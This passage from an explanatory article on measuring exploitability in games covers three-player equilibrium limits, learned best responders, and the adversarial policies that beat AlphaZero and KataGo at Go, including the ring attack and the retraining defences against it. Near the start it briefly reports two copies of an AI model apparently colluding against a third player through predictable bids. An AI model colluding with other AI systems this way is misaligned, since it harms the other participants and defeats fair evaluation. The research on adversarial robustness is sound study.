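### Why three players are different

In a two-player zero-sum game, an agent whose exploitability is zero cannot lose on average to any opponent. This guarantee no longer holds with a third player, even if the game is still zero-sum.

Suppose three players each choose heads or tails. If one player's choice differs from the other two, that player pays each of them one unit. If all three agree, nobody pays. When everyone chooses at random, no player can gain by switching alone, because both choices are equally good against two random opponents. A trained responder facing two copies of the random agent would therefore win nothing on average. But two opponents can both always choose heads, without communicating during play. The random agent then differs from them half the time and loses two units each time, an average of one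 unit per game.

Solly's score of 0.25 measures what one player can gain while the other two keep playing Solly's strategy. It is good evidence that three copies of Solly are not in equilibrium, but it doesn't give an upper bound on what Solly could lose to two opponents who both play differently. Something like this may have happened when Dewey and colleagues seated Solly with two copies of OpenAI's o3 model. One copy won 15 units per 100 rounds, while the other lost 12 and Solly lost only 3. The researchers suggest that each copy's predictable bids revealed its hand to the other, and describe this as a subtle form of collusion.

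### How a weak learner makes an agent look safe

A learning responder must encounter a weakness before it can exploit it. Suppose an agent loses badly after one sequence of five moves by its opponent, and a responder exploring at random picks each of those moves a tenth of the time. The sequence then comes up once in 100,000 games on average. A responder that explores for 50,000 games has a 61% chance of never seeing it. If that happens and the agent has no other weakness, the agent will appear unexploitable.

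Chance in training can also make a large difference. *NashDreamer* reports tests on 13-card Goofspiel and a small version of Battleship, both too large for exact scoring. For each seat, ten PPO responders trained from different random starts against the same frozen agent, and each then played 100,000 games. The table gives NashConv for agents near the end of training, using either the best of the ten responders or their average. Some agents trained partly on games simulated by a neural network that had learned the rules, and one reused its old games.

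| Training method | Goofspiel, best | Goofspiel, average | Battleship, best | Battleship, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMD | 0.732 | 0.684 | 1.022 | 0.831 |
| MMD with simulated games | 0.763 | 0.708 | 0.817 | 0.612 |
| R-NaD | 0.356 | 0.279 | 1.155 | 0.937 |
| R-NaD with reused games | 0.499 | 0.434 | 1.223 | 1.007 |
| R-NaD with simulated games | 0.168 | 0.093 | 1.169 | 0.912 |

For every agent in Goofspiel, the average of the ten is 0.05 to 0.08 below the best. This gap is only 7% of MMD's figure but 45% of the least exploitable agent's. The best of the ten probably also falls short of a true best response, and as in the tests of ISMCTS-BR, a shortfall of the same size matters most for the least exploitable agents.

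*NashDreamer* treats these figures as comparable between agents because every responder had the same amount of training. That is reasonable if the agents are about equally hard to learn against, which the experiment does not test. The main rankings are the same whether one uses the best or the average, although the versions of R-NaD with and without simulated games swap places in Battleship, where they are nearly tied.

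The results also suggest that the ranking by Rudolph and colleagues may not carry over to larger games. MMD usually beat R-NaD in their five games and did so again in Battleship, but in 13-card Goofspiel the responders won about twice as much from MMD as from R-NaD. However, *NashDreamer* used general settings for MMD without tuning them for each game.

A responder has clearly failed if it does worse than the tested agent's own strategy would do in the same seat, since a best response can always copy the agent. In *NashDreamer*, the average over the ten responders falls below this level against two of the ten agents trained with R-NaD and simulated games in Goofspiel. No result in the table falls below it when the best responder is used instead. Passing this check is weak evidence that a responder is strong, because one that had only learned to copy the agent would also pass.

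### Using several responders

Ten runs of the same learning method can all miss the same weakness. *Mean-Field Diffuser* (Li, Wang and Jin, 2026) used three different methods to measure how much one agent could gain by deviating from a strategy shared by a population of up to 10,000 agents, and reported the highest result. The responder's task is the same as in a two-player zero-sum game, since everyone else's strategy stays fixed.

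One responder learned with PPO and another with REINFORCE, an older policy-gradient method. The third looked one step ahead and chose the action with the highest estimated value. The PPO and one-step responders each reached at least 97% of REINFORCE's result in two test environments and at least 94% in the third, a battle between two teams. More training changed the results by less than 1%.

Choosing the highest result introduces a small upward bias, which a researcher can remove by replaying the winner in new games. Including ordinary opponents also helps, since they did better than the trained responder against two of the sumo agents.

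Agreement between responders is weaker evidence than it looks. In one of the environments used by Li and colleagues, each agent acts only once, so looking one step ahead covers the whole game and the third responder was very unlikely to produce a different result. The tests on the reconstructed Slumbot show this more clearly, since LBR and ISMCTS-BR won nearly the same amount and CDBR then won considerably more.

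## AlphaZero in Go: a trained responder against a strong agent

AlphaZero searches before every move, unlike the agents in the previous section. In *Approximate Exploitability*, Timbers and colleagues trained ISMCTS-BR, the responder they had tried on Slumbot, against two versions of AlphaZero that play Go. The responder won games from both, but these wins don't mean the same thing as winnings in poker, because Go has no luck or hidden information.

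### Why a single flaw is enough

In Go, an opponent who knows of an agent's mistake may be able to steer every game towards it, whereas in poker a mistake costs the agent money only on the hands where it comes up, and no opponent can choose the cards.

A much smaller game shows the effect. Two players start with ten counters and take turns removing one or two, and whoever takes the last counter wins. The first player can always win by leaving nine, then six, then three. Suppose an agent plays this perfectly, except that with five counters left it takes one when it should take two. As first player it leaves nine and then six. The agent wins if the opponent then takes two, but if the opponent takes one, the agent makes its mistake and leaves four, and the opponent can win by taking one to leave three.

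An opponent that moves at random from the second seat beats this agent at most a quarter of the time, but a best response beats it every time. If a win is worth 1 and a loss −1, the agent gets −1 in the first seat, where the game value is 1, so it falls short by 2. In the second seat the game value is already −1, so the agent cannot fall short. Its exploitability is the average over the two seats, which is 1, the highest possible in this game. An agent that resigns on its first move has the same exploitability.

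The same reasoning applies to any finite game without chance, hidden information or draws. The player in one of the two seats can force a win. An agent that never randomises therefore has an exploitability of either 0 or 1, because from that seat it either wins every game or loses to some fixed sequence of moves.

Draws and randomness in the agent's own play both allow values in between. If perfect play in chess leads to a draw, as most experts believe, an agent that can be beaten only when it plays Black has an exploitability of 0.5. If the agent with the counters made its mistake only 30% of the time, its exploitability would be 0.30.

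### What a win rate proves in Go

The general lower bound is the responder's average winnings over both seats. A responder that wins 20% of its games with each colour averages 0.20 − 0.80 = −0.60, which gives no useful bound.

Go allows a better bound. White gets extra points for moving second, usually including a half-point that rules out draws, so one colour must have a winning strategy. An agent playing that colour should never lose. Each loss leaves its payoff 2 below the game value, or 1 after averaging over the two seats, so its exploitability is at least the responder's win rate in those games. Nobody knows which colour has the winning strategy on the full board, so the bound has to be the lower of the responder's two win rates. If the responder wins 20% of its games with each colour, the agent's exploitability is at least 0.20. If it wins 40% with Black and none with White, the bound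 is 0, because Black may be the colour with the winning strategy.

These bounds have limited use for a strong Go program. Few people would expect AlphaZero to play perfectly, and if it always chose the same move in the same position, a single flaw that an opponent could reach and use to win would put its exploitability at 1. The amount of training and search a responder needs to find a flaw is more informative. An agent that always resigns would also have an exploitability of 1, but a responder needs no training to beat it. Timbers and colleagues had already found that two agents with nearly equal exploitability in Leduc hold'em took different amounts of training to beat.

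Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, test responders against another Go program, KataGo. They judge a responder by both its win rate and its training time, because otherwise someone could train an ordinary Go program for longer than the tested agent and present its wins as an attack. They also look for a cycle in which the responder beats the agent, the agent beats a third player, and the third player beats the responder. A responder in such a cycle is exploiting a specific weakness in the agent rather than playing better Go in general.

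### Two versions of AlphaZero

Timbers and colleagues tested two agents that differed in how they learned to evaluate positions. AlphaZero MSE followed the original design, which trains the network to predict the game's final result. AlphaZero TD25 learned from a target 25 steps ahead, so an evaluation at move 100 would be corrected towards the network's own evaluation at move 125. Such targets are usually less noisy than final results, but they can pass on the network's errors. Both agents ran 800 simulations before each move.

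Go has no hidden information, so ISMCTS-BR has no range to track, and its search becomes ordinary Monte Carlo tree search against a fixed opponent. That search simulated the opponent using AlphaZero's network instead of the full program, so the responder planned against a weaker player than it actually faced, which probably lowered its win rate. Wang and colleagues point out that running the opponent's full search at each of its simulated turns multiplies the computation by the size of that search, here a factor of 800.

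As a check, the responder played Go against an agent that moves at random and won every game. This test is very easy, but no exact score exists for any harder test in Go.

The table gives the results at 800 simulations, before any curriculum. The last column counts every opponent in the experiment, including the other version of AlphaZero.

| Tested agent | Games won against the other version | Games lost to the trained responder | Most games lost to any opponent |
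|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero MSE | 23.25% | about 20% | 76.75% (to TD25) |
| AlphaZero TD25 | 76.75% | about 40% | about 40% (to the responder) |

TD25 was clearly the stronger player. MSE scored 23.25% against it, which puts MSE 207 points behind on the Elo scale, where a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. Yet the responder beat TD25 about twice as often as it beat MSE. Timbers and colleagues conclude that MSE is less exploitable, and that a designer who compared the two only in direct games would choose TD25 without learning that it did worse against the responder.

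The second half of that conclusion is sound, but the first half is too strong. TD25 is also a legal opponent for MSE, so if the two versions played each colour equally often, TD25's wins show that MSE's exploitability is at least 0.7675 − 0.2325 = 0.535. The responder's 20% win rate against MSE supports a lower bound no higher than 0.20. The best opponent against TD25 in the table won about 40% of games, which supports a lower bound no higher than 0.40. MSE therefore has the higher proven lower bound, although Timbers and colleagues call it less exploitable.

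In this experiment, the responder learned to beat the stronger agent more easily than the weaker one, so strength in ordinary play did not predict resistance to a trained opponent. This is only one comparison between two agents, though, and chance affects how soon a learning responder finds a weakness.

How much exploitability matters depends on who will face the agent. Timbers and colleagues suggest that a designer may reasonably give more weight to direct games if adversaries will have little access to the agent and cannot probe it.

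### Raising the search in stages

A responder trained from scratch against a strong agent has trouble learning because it loses every game. ISMCTS-BR trains its network to predict results, and if every result is −1, the network learns to predict −1 for every position. Every move in the search then has the same average value, so the search mostly follows the network's existing move probabilities, and training on those searches doesn't teach the network how to win.

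Timbers and colleagues worked around this with a curriculum. They first trained the responder against AlphaZero with a single simulation per move, which makes AlphaZero play more or less whatever move its network outputs. They then continued training the responder against AlphaZero with 10 simulations, followed by 50, 100, 200, 400 and 800. AlphaZero uses the same network at every stage, so it may still play badly in positions the network evaluates wrongly, even when it searches more.

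The curriculum helped a great deal. *Approximate Exploitability* reports results of "around 90%" without giving the number of simulations, so a reader could take this as the win rate against AlphaZero with the full 800. But Wang and colleagues, working from the paper's graph, say the responder won 90% against AlphaZero without search and 65% against AlphaZero with 800 visits. The two accounts are consistent if the paper's 90% comes from the easiest stage of the curriculum.

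On that reading, 65% is the figure to compare with the earlier 20% and 40%, because all three are for 800 simulations. If the responder played each colour equally often, 65% implies an exploitability of at least 0.65 − 0.35 = 0.30, and 90% implies at least 0.80 for the version without search. Some of the improvement may come from more training, since a seven-stage curriculum can add up to a longer run.

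The responder's 65% is still lower than the 76.75% that TD25 achieved against MSE. If MSE was the agent in the curriculum experiment, a slightly different AlphaZero still did better against it than the trained responder. The agent had the same amount of search before and after the responder's result rose from at most 40% to 65%. Only the responder's training had changed, so the increase shows how misleading the first estimates were.

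The drop from 90% to 65% suggests that search protects the agent to some extent. In a discussion below the blog post *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes*, Gleave notes that Monte Carlo tree search is guaranteed to find the right move however bad the network's outputs are, but only in the limit of infinite search. In Go, 800 simulations are far from that limit.

### Chess and the missing first win

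An early version of the paper, from 2020, also covered chess. The responder beat a copy of AlphaZero saved early in training but failed against later copies, probably because it never won a game against them and so had nothing to learn from.

As with other learning responders that never find a weakness, this failure provides very little evidence about how exploitable the later checkpoints are. It also makes the difficulty measure hard to use, since a run without a single win shows only that finding the flaw takes more effort than the researchers put in, not how much more.

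The responder can get its first win against a version of the agent with weakened search, as in the Go curriculum, which reduces the number of simulations but leaves the network unchanged. It can also start against early checkpoints, but these have different networks, so this works only if later checkpoints keep some of the same weaknesses.

### How strong the tested agent was

The result would matter less if the agent were mediocre. AlphaZero's developers never released it, and the copy that Timbers and colleagues used had not played KataGo or any human. Wang and colleagues therefore estimated the copy's strength at 800 simulations by linking it to players of known strength. They converted most of the results to the rating scale of a website that ranks professionals, where the top player was then rated 3,845.

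| Reference player | AlphaZero's lead in Elo | What this implies |
|---|---|---|
| GnuGo, an older Go program | 2,099 | Rating of 3,174, in the world's top 300 or so |
| Pachi, with 100,000 steps of search | 1,230 | Rating of 3,419, around the top 100 |
| Pachi, with 10,000 steps of search | 1,868 | Rating of 3,813, close to the best human |
| Lee Sedol, by way of several AlphaGo versions | 31 | Slightly stronger than Lee Sedol |

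The estimates range from a solid professional to slightly better than any human. The rating gaps are too wide for any of them to be precise. Against an opponent rated 1,868 points higher, Pachi would win about one game in 47,000, and a small error in how well the scale fits such lopsided matches would change the estimate a lot. The Lee Sedol estimate avoids a wide final gap, but it relies on a chain of comparisons between programs and on the assumption that a match with two hours per player is informative about play at one second a move.

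All four estimates also rely on the assumption that strength is transitive, meaning that a player who beats a second player by some margin will beat everyone the second player beats. The responder's success is a reason to doubt this for unusual opponents. The assumption is probably close enough for ordinary opponents, and few people could beat a player of even the lowest estimated strength.

### A win at the scoring stage

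The 2020 version of the paper also gives some idea of how the responder won at Go. AlphaZero passed near the end of the game in a position it had misjudged, and the responder won on the score.

A Go player may pass instead of placing a stone, and the game ends when both pass in a row. Human players then agree which stones are dead, meaning they could not avoid capture, and remove them. Go programs generally use rules that skip this step and count every remaining stone as alive. Under these rules, a connected area of empty points counts for a player only if it touches none of the opponent's stones. A player can therefore lose all the points in an area of 40 connected empty points if it contains a single opposing stone that the player doesn't capture before the game ends. A program that passes too early lets its opponent end the game at the current score by passing too.

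Search should catch such an error, because one more pass ends the game and gives an exact result without a network evaluation. But the program may rarely or never simulate that pass if its network rates it as a poor move for the opponent.

This weakness resembles the first one that Wang and colleagues found in KataGo, which also involved passing too early. Wang and colleagues argue that because two teams succeeded against unrelated code, the vulnerability must lie in AlphaZero-style training as a whole rather than in a programming error. The blog post goes further, describing the two teams' exploits as distinct and calling this strong evidence that the approach is intrinsically vulnerable.

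The evidence for two distinct exploits is weak. When a reader questioned the claim, Gleave explained that it rested mainly on a picture of one final board in the early version. That board did not look like the result of KataGo's second weakness, the capture of a large ring of stones. The picture came without the moves that led to it. The reader replied that AlphaZero's trouble with passing, as described, sounded very much like KataGo's first weakness. If so, the two programs may have shared a flaw in how they handle the end of the game. A shared flaw would still rule out a bug in one program's code, but we could infer less from it about the rest of their play.

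The same reader suggested that the responder might also have found the ring weakness in AlphaZero if it had got past the passing trick. Training that rewards wins gives a responder little incentive to find a second weakness once the first one works. This doesn't weaken the bound in a game where a single flaw can determine the exploitability score. But the amount of training shows only how hard it was to find whichever flaw the responder found first, so a designer who repairs that flaw has to train a new responder to learn how hard the next one is to find.

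## KataGo and the adversary that beats it

David Wu released KataGo, an open-source Go program, in 2019. It learned by playing against itself, much as AlphaZero did, and by 2022 it was the strongest Go program available to the public. Wang and colleagues trained two responders against it, which they call adversaries. The first, called the passing adversary here, wins by getting KataGo to pass too early. The second, the ring adversary, wins by capturing large ring-shaped groups of stones. The ring adversary won more than 97% of its games against KataGo when KataGo was set to play well above the level of any human, although a novice could beat the ring adversary.

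Unlike the AlphaZero copy in the previous section, KataGo is available to anyone, so Wu and many other Go players have been able to check the results independently.

### Training against a frozen KataGo

Wang and colleagues assumed that an attacker could run KataGo's network on any position and read its output, but could not see the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Anyone who can run a copy of a Go program has this kind of access. KataGo's strategy stayed fixed throughout. During a game, the adversary could only place stones or pass, like any other player.

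A program that learns by self-play learns from both sides' moves. The adversaries played all their training games against KataGo and learned only from positions where it was their turn. Learning from KataGo's turns as well would have taught them to imitate KataGo.

Before each move, an adversary runs a Monte Carlo tree search, usually with 600 visits. At its own turns in the search, it picks moves by the usual rule, using its own network. At KataGo's turns, it samples a move from the probabilities KataGo's network gives for that position. It values a move by averaging its network's evaluations of the later positions where it is to play and the results of any games that finish within the search.

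This treats KataGo as if it did no search. Wang and colleagues also built a recursive version, which runs KataGo's search at each of its simulated turns, but it was so slow that they used it only in small tests.

Each adversary starts with random weights and loses almost every game. The same problem stopped the AlphaZero responder from learning in chess. It is less serious here because the adversaries use KataGo's training method, which also trains the network to predict details such as which player will own each point at the end of the game. The network can learn to predict these details from lost games just as well as from won ones.

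Wang and colleagues also used a curriculum. Networks from throughout KataGo's training are public, so an adversary could start against an early network and move on to a later one once the adversary won more than half its games. The passing adversary went through six networks, all without search. The ring adversary went through 28 stages, first against eleven networks without search and then against the strongest of them with search increasing from 2 visits to 131,072. In the stages with search, it had to win 75% of its games before moving on.

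### A win by passing

Without search, KataGo plays at about the level of a top-100 European player. The passing adversary won 1,047 of 1,048 games (99.9%) against this version. Training the adversary took the equivalent of about 20 days on one V100 graphics card, or 0.13% of the computing used to train KataGo.

The adversary secures one corner and lets KataGo surround the rest of the board. It also leaves a few stones in KataGo's area, where KataGo could easily capture them. KataGo passes without capturing them, the adversary passes too, and the game ends. Under the computer scoring rules, the adversary's corner counts in full, while the stones it left behind keep most of KataGo's area from counting for either player.

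Wang and colleagues examined 250 of these games. KataGo passed in 247 of them and lost all 247. After KataGo's last move, its network predicted a win by 135 points on average, although one more pass would end the game with KataGo losing by 86.

A small amount of search is enough to protect KataGo from this adversary. When KataGo used 8 visits, the adversary's win rate fell to 15%, though it was 88% with the recursive search. At 16 visits, the adversary with recursive search won only 8% of games, and at 32 or more KataGo was safe.

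### The objection about scoring rules

Many Go players did not accept the passing win as a real defeat. Under human rules, KataGo would win easily, because the adversary's scattered stones would count as dead. In the online discussion *adversarial policies beat professional level go ais*, several people argued that KataGo was playing by human rules and that the researchers had scored the games by different ones.

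This version of the objection is wrong. KataGo's network receives the scoring rules as input, and it was trained on several sets of rules. Wang and colleagues used one of the most common sets and switched off the optional features that make KataGo pass more readily against people. More search also made KataGo stop passing, which would not be expected if it had been playing to win under human rules.

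One critic noticed that KataGo's training rules exempt a player from capturing dead stones in territory surrounded by groups that would survive even if the player passed on every turn. But KataGo's groups in these games were not yet that secure, so the exemption did not apply and KataGo would have lost under its training rules too. The critic withdrew the claim.

Another participant made a narrower, stronger objection, arguing that such positions are probably rare in training and look very similar to ones where passing is harmless. The network is meant to suggest moves for the search, and hardly anyone uses KataGo with so little search that this mistake matters. The result is a valid measurement of KataGo without search, since Wang and colleagues told it which rules applied, but it provides little evidence about the program as people normally use it.

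CHAI's *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failures Modes* (2023), the researchers' account for general readers, responds that KataGo has no built-in model of how humans play, so its safety under human rules is largely luck. It adds that the weakness may have lasted for years because it didn't affect games against people.

### Capturing a ring

Wang and colleagues then patched KataGo so that it could pass only when all its remaining legal moves were inside completely secure territory. The patched version won all 1,000 games against the passing adversary. It was slightly weaker than the original in ordinary play, winning 456 of their 1,000 games without search. Repeating the training against the patched version produced the ring adversary.

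The ring adversary relies on capturing a ring of KataGo's stones. A player captures a connected group by filling all the empty points next to it, called its liberties. In a typical game, the adversary builds a small group that looks dead. KataGo surrounds it, and the surrounding stones link up to form a ring. The adversary then slowly surrounds the ring from the outside and captures it.

Wang and colleagues describe one such game in detail, against patched KataGo with 1,600 visits. The adversary opened with poor moves, and KataGo's estimated chance of winning was above 90% before move 10. The adversary began the small inner group at move 20 and the outer encirclement at move 74. KataGo could have saved its ring at any time until move 189, with moves that a player with only a few months' experience might find. In many of these games, KataGo's estimate stays above 99% until just before the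 capture.

The table gives the ring adversary's results. It used 600 visits in every match.

| Version of KataGo | KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patched | No search | 1,048 | 100% |
| Original | No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| Patched | 4,096 | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| Original | 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| Original | 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| Original | 10 million | 50 | 72% |

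The win rate of more than 97% in the paper's abstract is against the original KataGo with 4,096 visits. The 95.7% is against the patched version with the same amount of search, and the 72% is against the original with about 2,400 times as much. The 72% comes from only 50 games, so its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 57% to 84%.

The test against the original matters because the patch created a new weakness. In some positions the best move is to pass, and the patched version had to play a losing move instead. Wang and colleagues trained another adversary that learned to exploit this, but it lost to the original KataGo. The ring adversary beat both versions, so its success did not depend on the patch.

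Training the adversary took about 2,223 days of V100 time, or 14% of the compute estimated for training KataGo. That estimate is a lower bound, so the true share may be smaller. The adversary trained on about 1 million games, less than 2% of KataGo's 57 million, but the later games took a lot of compute because KataGo searched so deeply before each move. An earlier version of the adversary, trained with 7.6% as much compute as KataGo, already won 94% of games against the patched KataGo with 4,096 visits. CHAI reports this earlier result, so its figures differ from the paper's.

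### From win rates to exploitability

The margin of victory doesn't count in Go, so the bound on exploitability depends only on the adversary's win rate. If the adversary played both colours equally often, its 97.3% win rate means that KataGo with 4,096 visits has an exploitability of at least 0.973 − 0.027 = 0.946, out of a possible 1, apart from sampling error. The alternative bound for Go, the lower of the adversary's win rates as Black and as White, must then lie between 0.946 and 0.973, so it would add little.

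For KataGo with 10 million visits, the adversary's 72% win rate gives a lower bound on exploitability of 0.44, or about 0.15 at the bottom of the confidence interval. The adversary had never trained against more than 131,072 visits, and it simulated KataGo as doing no search. A responder trained against the deeper search might do better, so this result does not show that more search makes KataGo less exploitable.

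As with AlphaZero, the effort needed to find the weakness is more informative than the bound. The ring adversary needed about a million games to find it, and nobody seems to have exploited it before, even though professionals and enthusiasts had used KataGo heavily for years.

A critic quoted in *Adversarial Policies Beat Professional-Level Go AIs* pointed out that textbooks already explain that simple self-play can produce exploitable strategies. The researchers replied that most of the machine-learning experts they had spoken to expected the attack to fail. The textbook result implies that a weakness may exist, but it doesn't show how much training an opponent would need to find one in a program as strong as KataGo.

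### How far search helps

Ten million visits is far more than anyone uses in practice, and takes over an hour per move on a good home computer. Wang and colleagues therefore also looked at how much search KataGo would need to avoid the decisive mistake.

Researchers examined ten games that KataGo had lost with 1,600 visits and found the last position in each from which it could still have won. With 500,000 visits, KataGo preferred a winning move in eight of the ten positions. But these games came from an early version of the adversary, which had trained only against KataGo with up to 256 visits.

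The fully trained adversary sets deeper traps than the early copy. In a sample of 25 of its wins against KataGo with 10 million visits, the capture came an average of 8.4 moves after KataGo's last chance to save the game, compared with 6.4 moves in 25 wins by the early copy. In a further test, KataGo searched five positions from games it had lost with 1 million visits, this time using 1 billion visits for each. It still chose a losing move in all five.

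Extra search did not help the adversary much either. Against patched KataGo with 4,096 visits, it did best with 128 to 600 visits of its own, and more visits may have made it worse.

### Why KataGo misjudges rings

Wu offers an explanation in a comment below the essay *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*. In each layer of KataGo's network, information can travel only from one point to its neighbours. The network probably counts the liberties of a large group step by step along the connected stones. For example, if a count of three arrives at a stone from the east, and the stone has one liberty of its own, a count of four continues to the west.

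This works for a group that forms a line or branches like a tree. But in a large ring, the count can go around and include the same liberties more than once. A ring with five liberties could look as if it had ten or more, and KataGo would treat it as safe when it was close to being captured.

Avoiding this would take a more complicated method of counting, which training does little to encourage. Wu estimates that large rings whose survival is in doubt come up naturally in fewer than 0.1% of games. Small rings cause no trouble because they are very common and a few layers can cover the whole shape.

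Some evidence supports this account. When Wu edited positions that KataGo misjudged, so that the surrounding stones no longer linked up, the error disappeared, even when the inner group was still surrounded. Wang and colleagues compared the network's internal values for pairs of positions that differed by only a stone or two, one with a complete ring and one without. The values were similar up to the 25th layer. In the 26th, two or three of the 256 channels (separate maps of the board) differed across the whole board. The same channels did not stand out when the ring was already broken in both positions.

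These tests show that the ring itself causes the error and roughly where the error appears in the network, but they don't show that the network counts liberties twice. The essay's author doubts that double counting fully explains the error, because KataGo can solve simpler problems in which a group's liberties lie inside the group. Wu answers that those problems contain no large ring, and is more than 70% confident that the explanation is broadly right.

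### Other programs and human players

Wang and colleagues also tested the ring adversary, without further training, against two other strong programs. It won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero (6.1%) and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo (3.5%). Its search still simulated KataGo's moves, so it often mispredicted what these opponents would play.

Such low win rates give a weak bound on exploitability, at most about 0.06 for Leela Zero. They are still remarkable for an adversary that plays ordinary Go so badly. One of the researchers, commenting on the essay, notes that a player who beat the top-ranked human in 3.5% of games would be rated among the top 250 in the world. The adversary beat both programs by capturing rings. Wu also tested ring positions on Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and a third program, MiniGo, and all three misjudged them badly.

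The weakness is therefore not a bug in KataGo's code. It could come from AlphaZero-style training or from the type of network, and these tests cannot separate the two because all the programs share both.

People can use the method too. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the paper's authors, studied the adversary's games and then played without a computer's help. FAR AI's *Human games*, a page from the research organisation behind much of the project, lists the results:

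- Pelrine beat KataGo and Leela Zero when each used 100,000 visits per move.
- Against Leela Zero with 4,096 visits, Pelrine won 6 of 9 games.
- Against JBXKata005, a version of KataGo that was then the strongest program on the Go server KGS, Pelrine won 14 of 15. In the other game, Pelrine captured the ring but the program still had enough points to win.
- Pelrine also beat JBXKata005 after giving it a head start of nine stones. A top professional with that advantage would be almost certain to beat any opponent.

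According to CHAI, other players have since used the method against the programs Sai and Fine Art.

These results show that the adversary did not depend on a memorised sequence of moves or on reading KataGo's network during play. According to the essay, a strong player can beat the program by building a small group that can just survive inside its territory, letting the program surround that group, loosely surrounding the program's surrounding stones, and starting to fill their liberties. The program will usually play elsewhere until it is too late to save those stones.

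Pelrine's 14 wins in 15 games against JBXKata005 also give a lower bound on that agent's exploitability. The bound is about 0.87 if Pelrine played both colours about equally often, though 15 games are too few for a precise figure. Pelrine found this large bound by playing normal games on a public server, whereas in most of the poker tests the responder needed the complete strategy of the agent being tested.

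### Amateurs, the adversary and KataGo

Tony Wang, the paper's lead author and a novice at Go, played two games against each adversary. He beat the ring adversary by 36.5 and 65.5 points, and the passing adversary by more than 250 points both times. The researchers also put the ring adversary on KGS for a month, where it played over 2,300 games and ranked around 17 kyu, a beginner's level.

Novices can beat the adversary, the adversary beats KataGo, and KataGo beats professionals, who would easily beat a novice. Wang and colleagues had looked for this kind of cycle as a sign that an adversary is exploiting a specific weakness.

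The adversary was at some disadvantage against people because its search simulated them as if they were KataGo playing without search. Wang and colleagues doubt that a better model of human play would have helped much, since the adversary also does badly against some of KataGo's earlier networks.

A rating scale cannot represent such a cycle. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo with 512 visits would be rated about 4,500 on a scale where the top human then had 3,845. On that scale, a 97.3% win rate corresponds to a lead of about 620 points. Even if KataGo were no stronger with 4,096 visits than with 512, the adversary would need a rating above 5,100 to win that often, although its losses are those of a player with a beginner's rating.

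Cycles can involve even strong Go programs when one player has trained only to beat a particular opponent. Wang and colleagues point out that earlier research had suggested that games like Go become more transitive as players improve, which would make cycles mostly a problem for weak programs. That may still be true when all the players are trying to play well in general.

### The dispute over "superhuman"

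Wang and colleagues call programs like KataGo superhuman in the title of their paper. The essay's title says there are probably no superhuman Go programs, since strong amateurs can beat the best ones. Scientific American's *Can AI Be Superhuman?* also reports that the findings have cast doubt on whether the word fits.

One commenter objects that a computer found the weakness, using a substantial fraction of KataGo's own training budget, and that Pelrine only carried out the plan. Engadget's *Human convincingly beats AI at Go with help from a bot* describes the result similarly. The essayist disagrees, because chess and Go players have always prepared with books, friends and computers, and the win still belongs to the player at the board. A player also cannot memorise a reply to every position, so Pelrine had to understand the method well enough to apply it in new games.

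Another commenter objected to an earlier version of the essay that described Go as "unsolved", and the author changed the title. A program can be far better than any human without having solved Go, so its loss to a prepared opponent doesn't mean that a solved game has become unsolved.

KataGo is clearly stronger than any person in ordinary play. In July 2026 it played a three-game match against Shin Jin-seo, the top-ranked human. Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026) explains that Shin received a two-stone handicap because people can no longer compete with the best programs on even terms. Shin also had five hours of thinking time per game, while KataGo had 20 seconds per move, according to the Chinese newspaper 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026).

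Shin lost the first game badly and won the second by 4.5 points. He won the third by 11.5 points and took the match 2–1, according to a South Korean newspaper report, *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승* (강, 2026). The Chinese report puts the handicap at about 17 points, more than either winning margin. Its account of the second game describes Shin protecting this early lead and does not mention an attack on a ring.

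"Superhuman" can mean that a program would beat any person who plays normally, or that no person can beat it reliably. KataGo meets the first definition, but the version that Pelrine beat did not meet the second. Researchers who use ratings have the first in mind, which is reasonable for a program that people use to practise and analyse games. The second is closer to what exploitability measures, and it matters more if someone has a reason to look for a weakness. Retraining has not settled the matter, since FAR AI's *Adversarial policies in Go* reports that new adversaries also beat versions of KataGo trained to resist the ring attack.

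## KataGo retrained against its exploiters

David Wu began training KataGo against the ring attack in December 2022, after the researchers disclosed it to him. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2025) tested this defence and two of their own. The original ring adversary won few or no games against the defended programs when they used at least 512 visits per move. But the new adversaries that Tseng and colleagues trained against each program won more than half their games, even when the programs used 4,096 visits or more.

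The new adversaries learned in the same way as the original and also used 600 visits per move. Most started as copies of earlier adversaries, which takes less compute than starting from random weights. This section gives compute in GPU-days, or days of running one V100 graphics card. Unless stated otherwise, an adversary's total includes the compute used for the adversary it started from.

### Training on ring positions

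Wu's defence, positional adversarial training, changes where some of KataGo's self-play games begin. At first, 0.08% of games started from hand-written positions based on the original adversary's strategy. The share grew to a few tenths of a percent as Go players online found other ring positions that KataGo misjudged.

The retraining worked well against the original adversary. Without search, the 2022 network had lost every game to it, while the May 2023 network won 94.1% of 2,000 games, according to FAR AI. But after the researchers continued training the adversary against the new network, the adversary won 47% of games when the network searched with 4,096 visits per move.

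Twice more, retraining largely protected KataGo against an existing adversary but not against a new one. The original adversary never beat the December 2023 network, but a newly trained ring adversary did. In February 2024 Wu added positions from that adversary's games to KataGo's training, and by May the adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits had dropped from 65% to 3%. Tseng and colleagues then trained another adversary, which won 75% of its games against the updated network.

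| KataGo network | Cost of network | Newly trained adversary | Cost of adversary | KataGo's visits | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | 21,681 | Original ring | 2,223 | 4,096 | 97% |
| May 2023 | 25,888 | Ring | 3,378 | 4,096 | 47% |
| December 2023 | 33,482 | Ring | 4,476 | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023 | 33,482 | Ring | 4,476 | 65,536 | 27% |
| December 2023 | 33,482 | Gift | 1,865 | 512 | 91% |
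| May 2024 | 41,511 | Large ring | 3,671 | 4,096 | 75% |
| May 2024 | 41,511 | Large ring | 3,671 | 65,536 | 56% |

(The original adversary cost about 10% as much as the network it beat. The earlier figure of 14% used a lower estimate of KataGo's training cost.)

The researchers estimate that the December 2023 network needs only 64 visits to play better than any human, so all these results are for superhuman settings.

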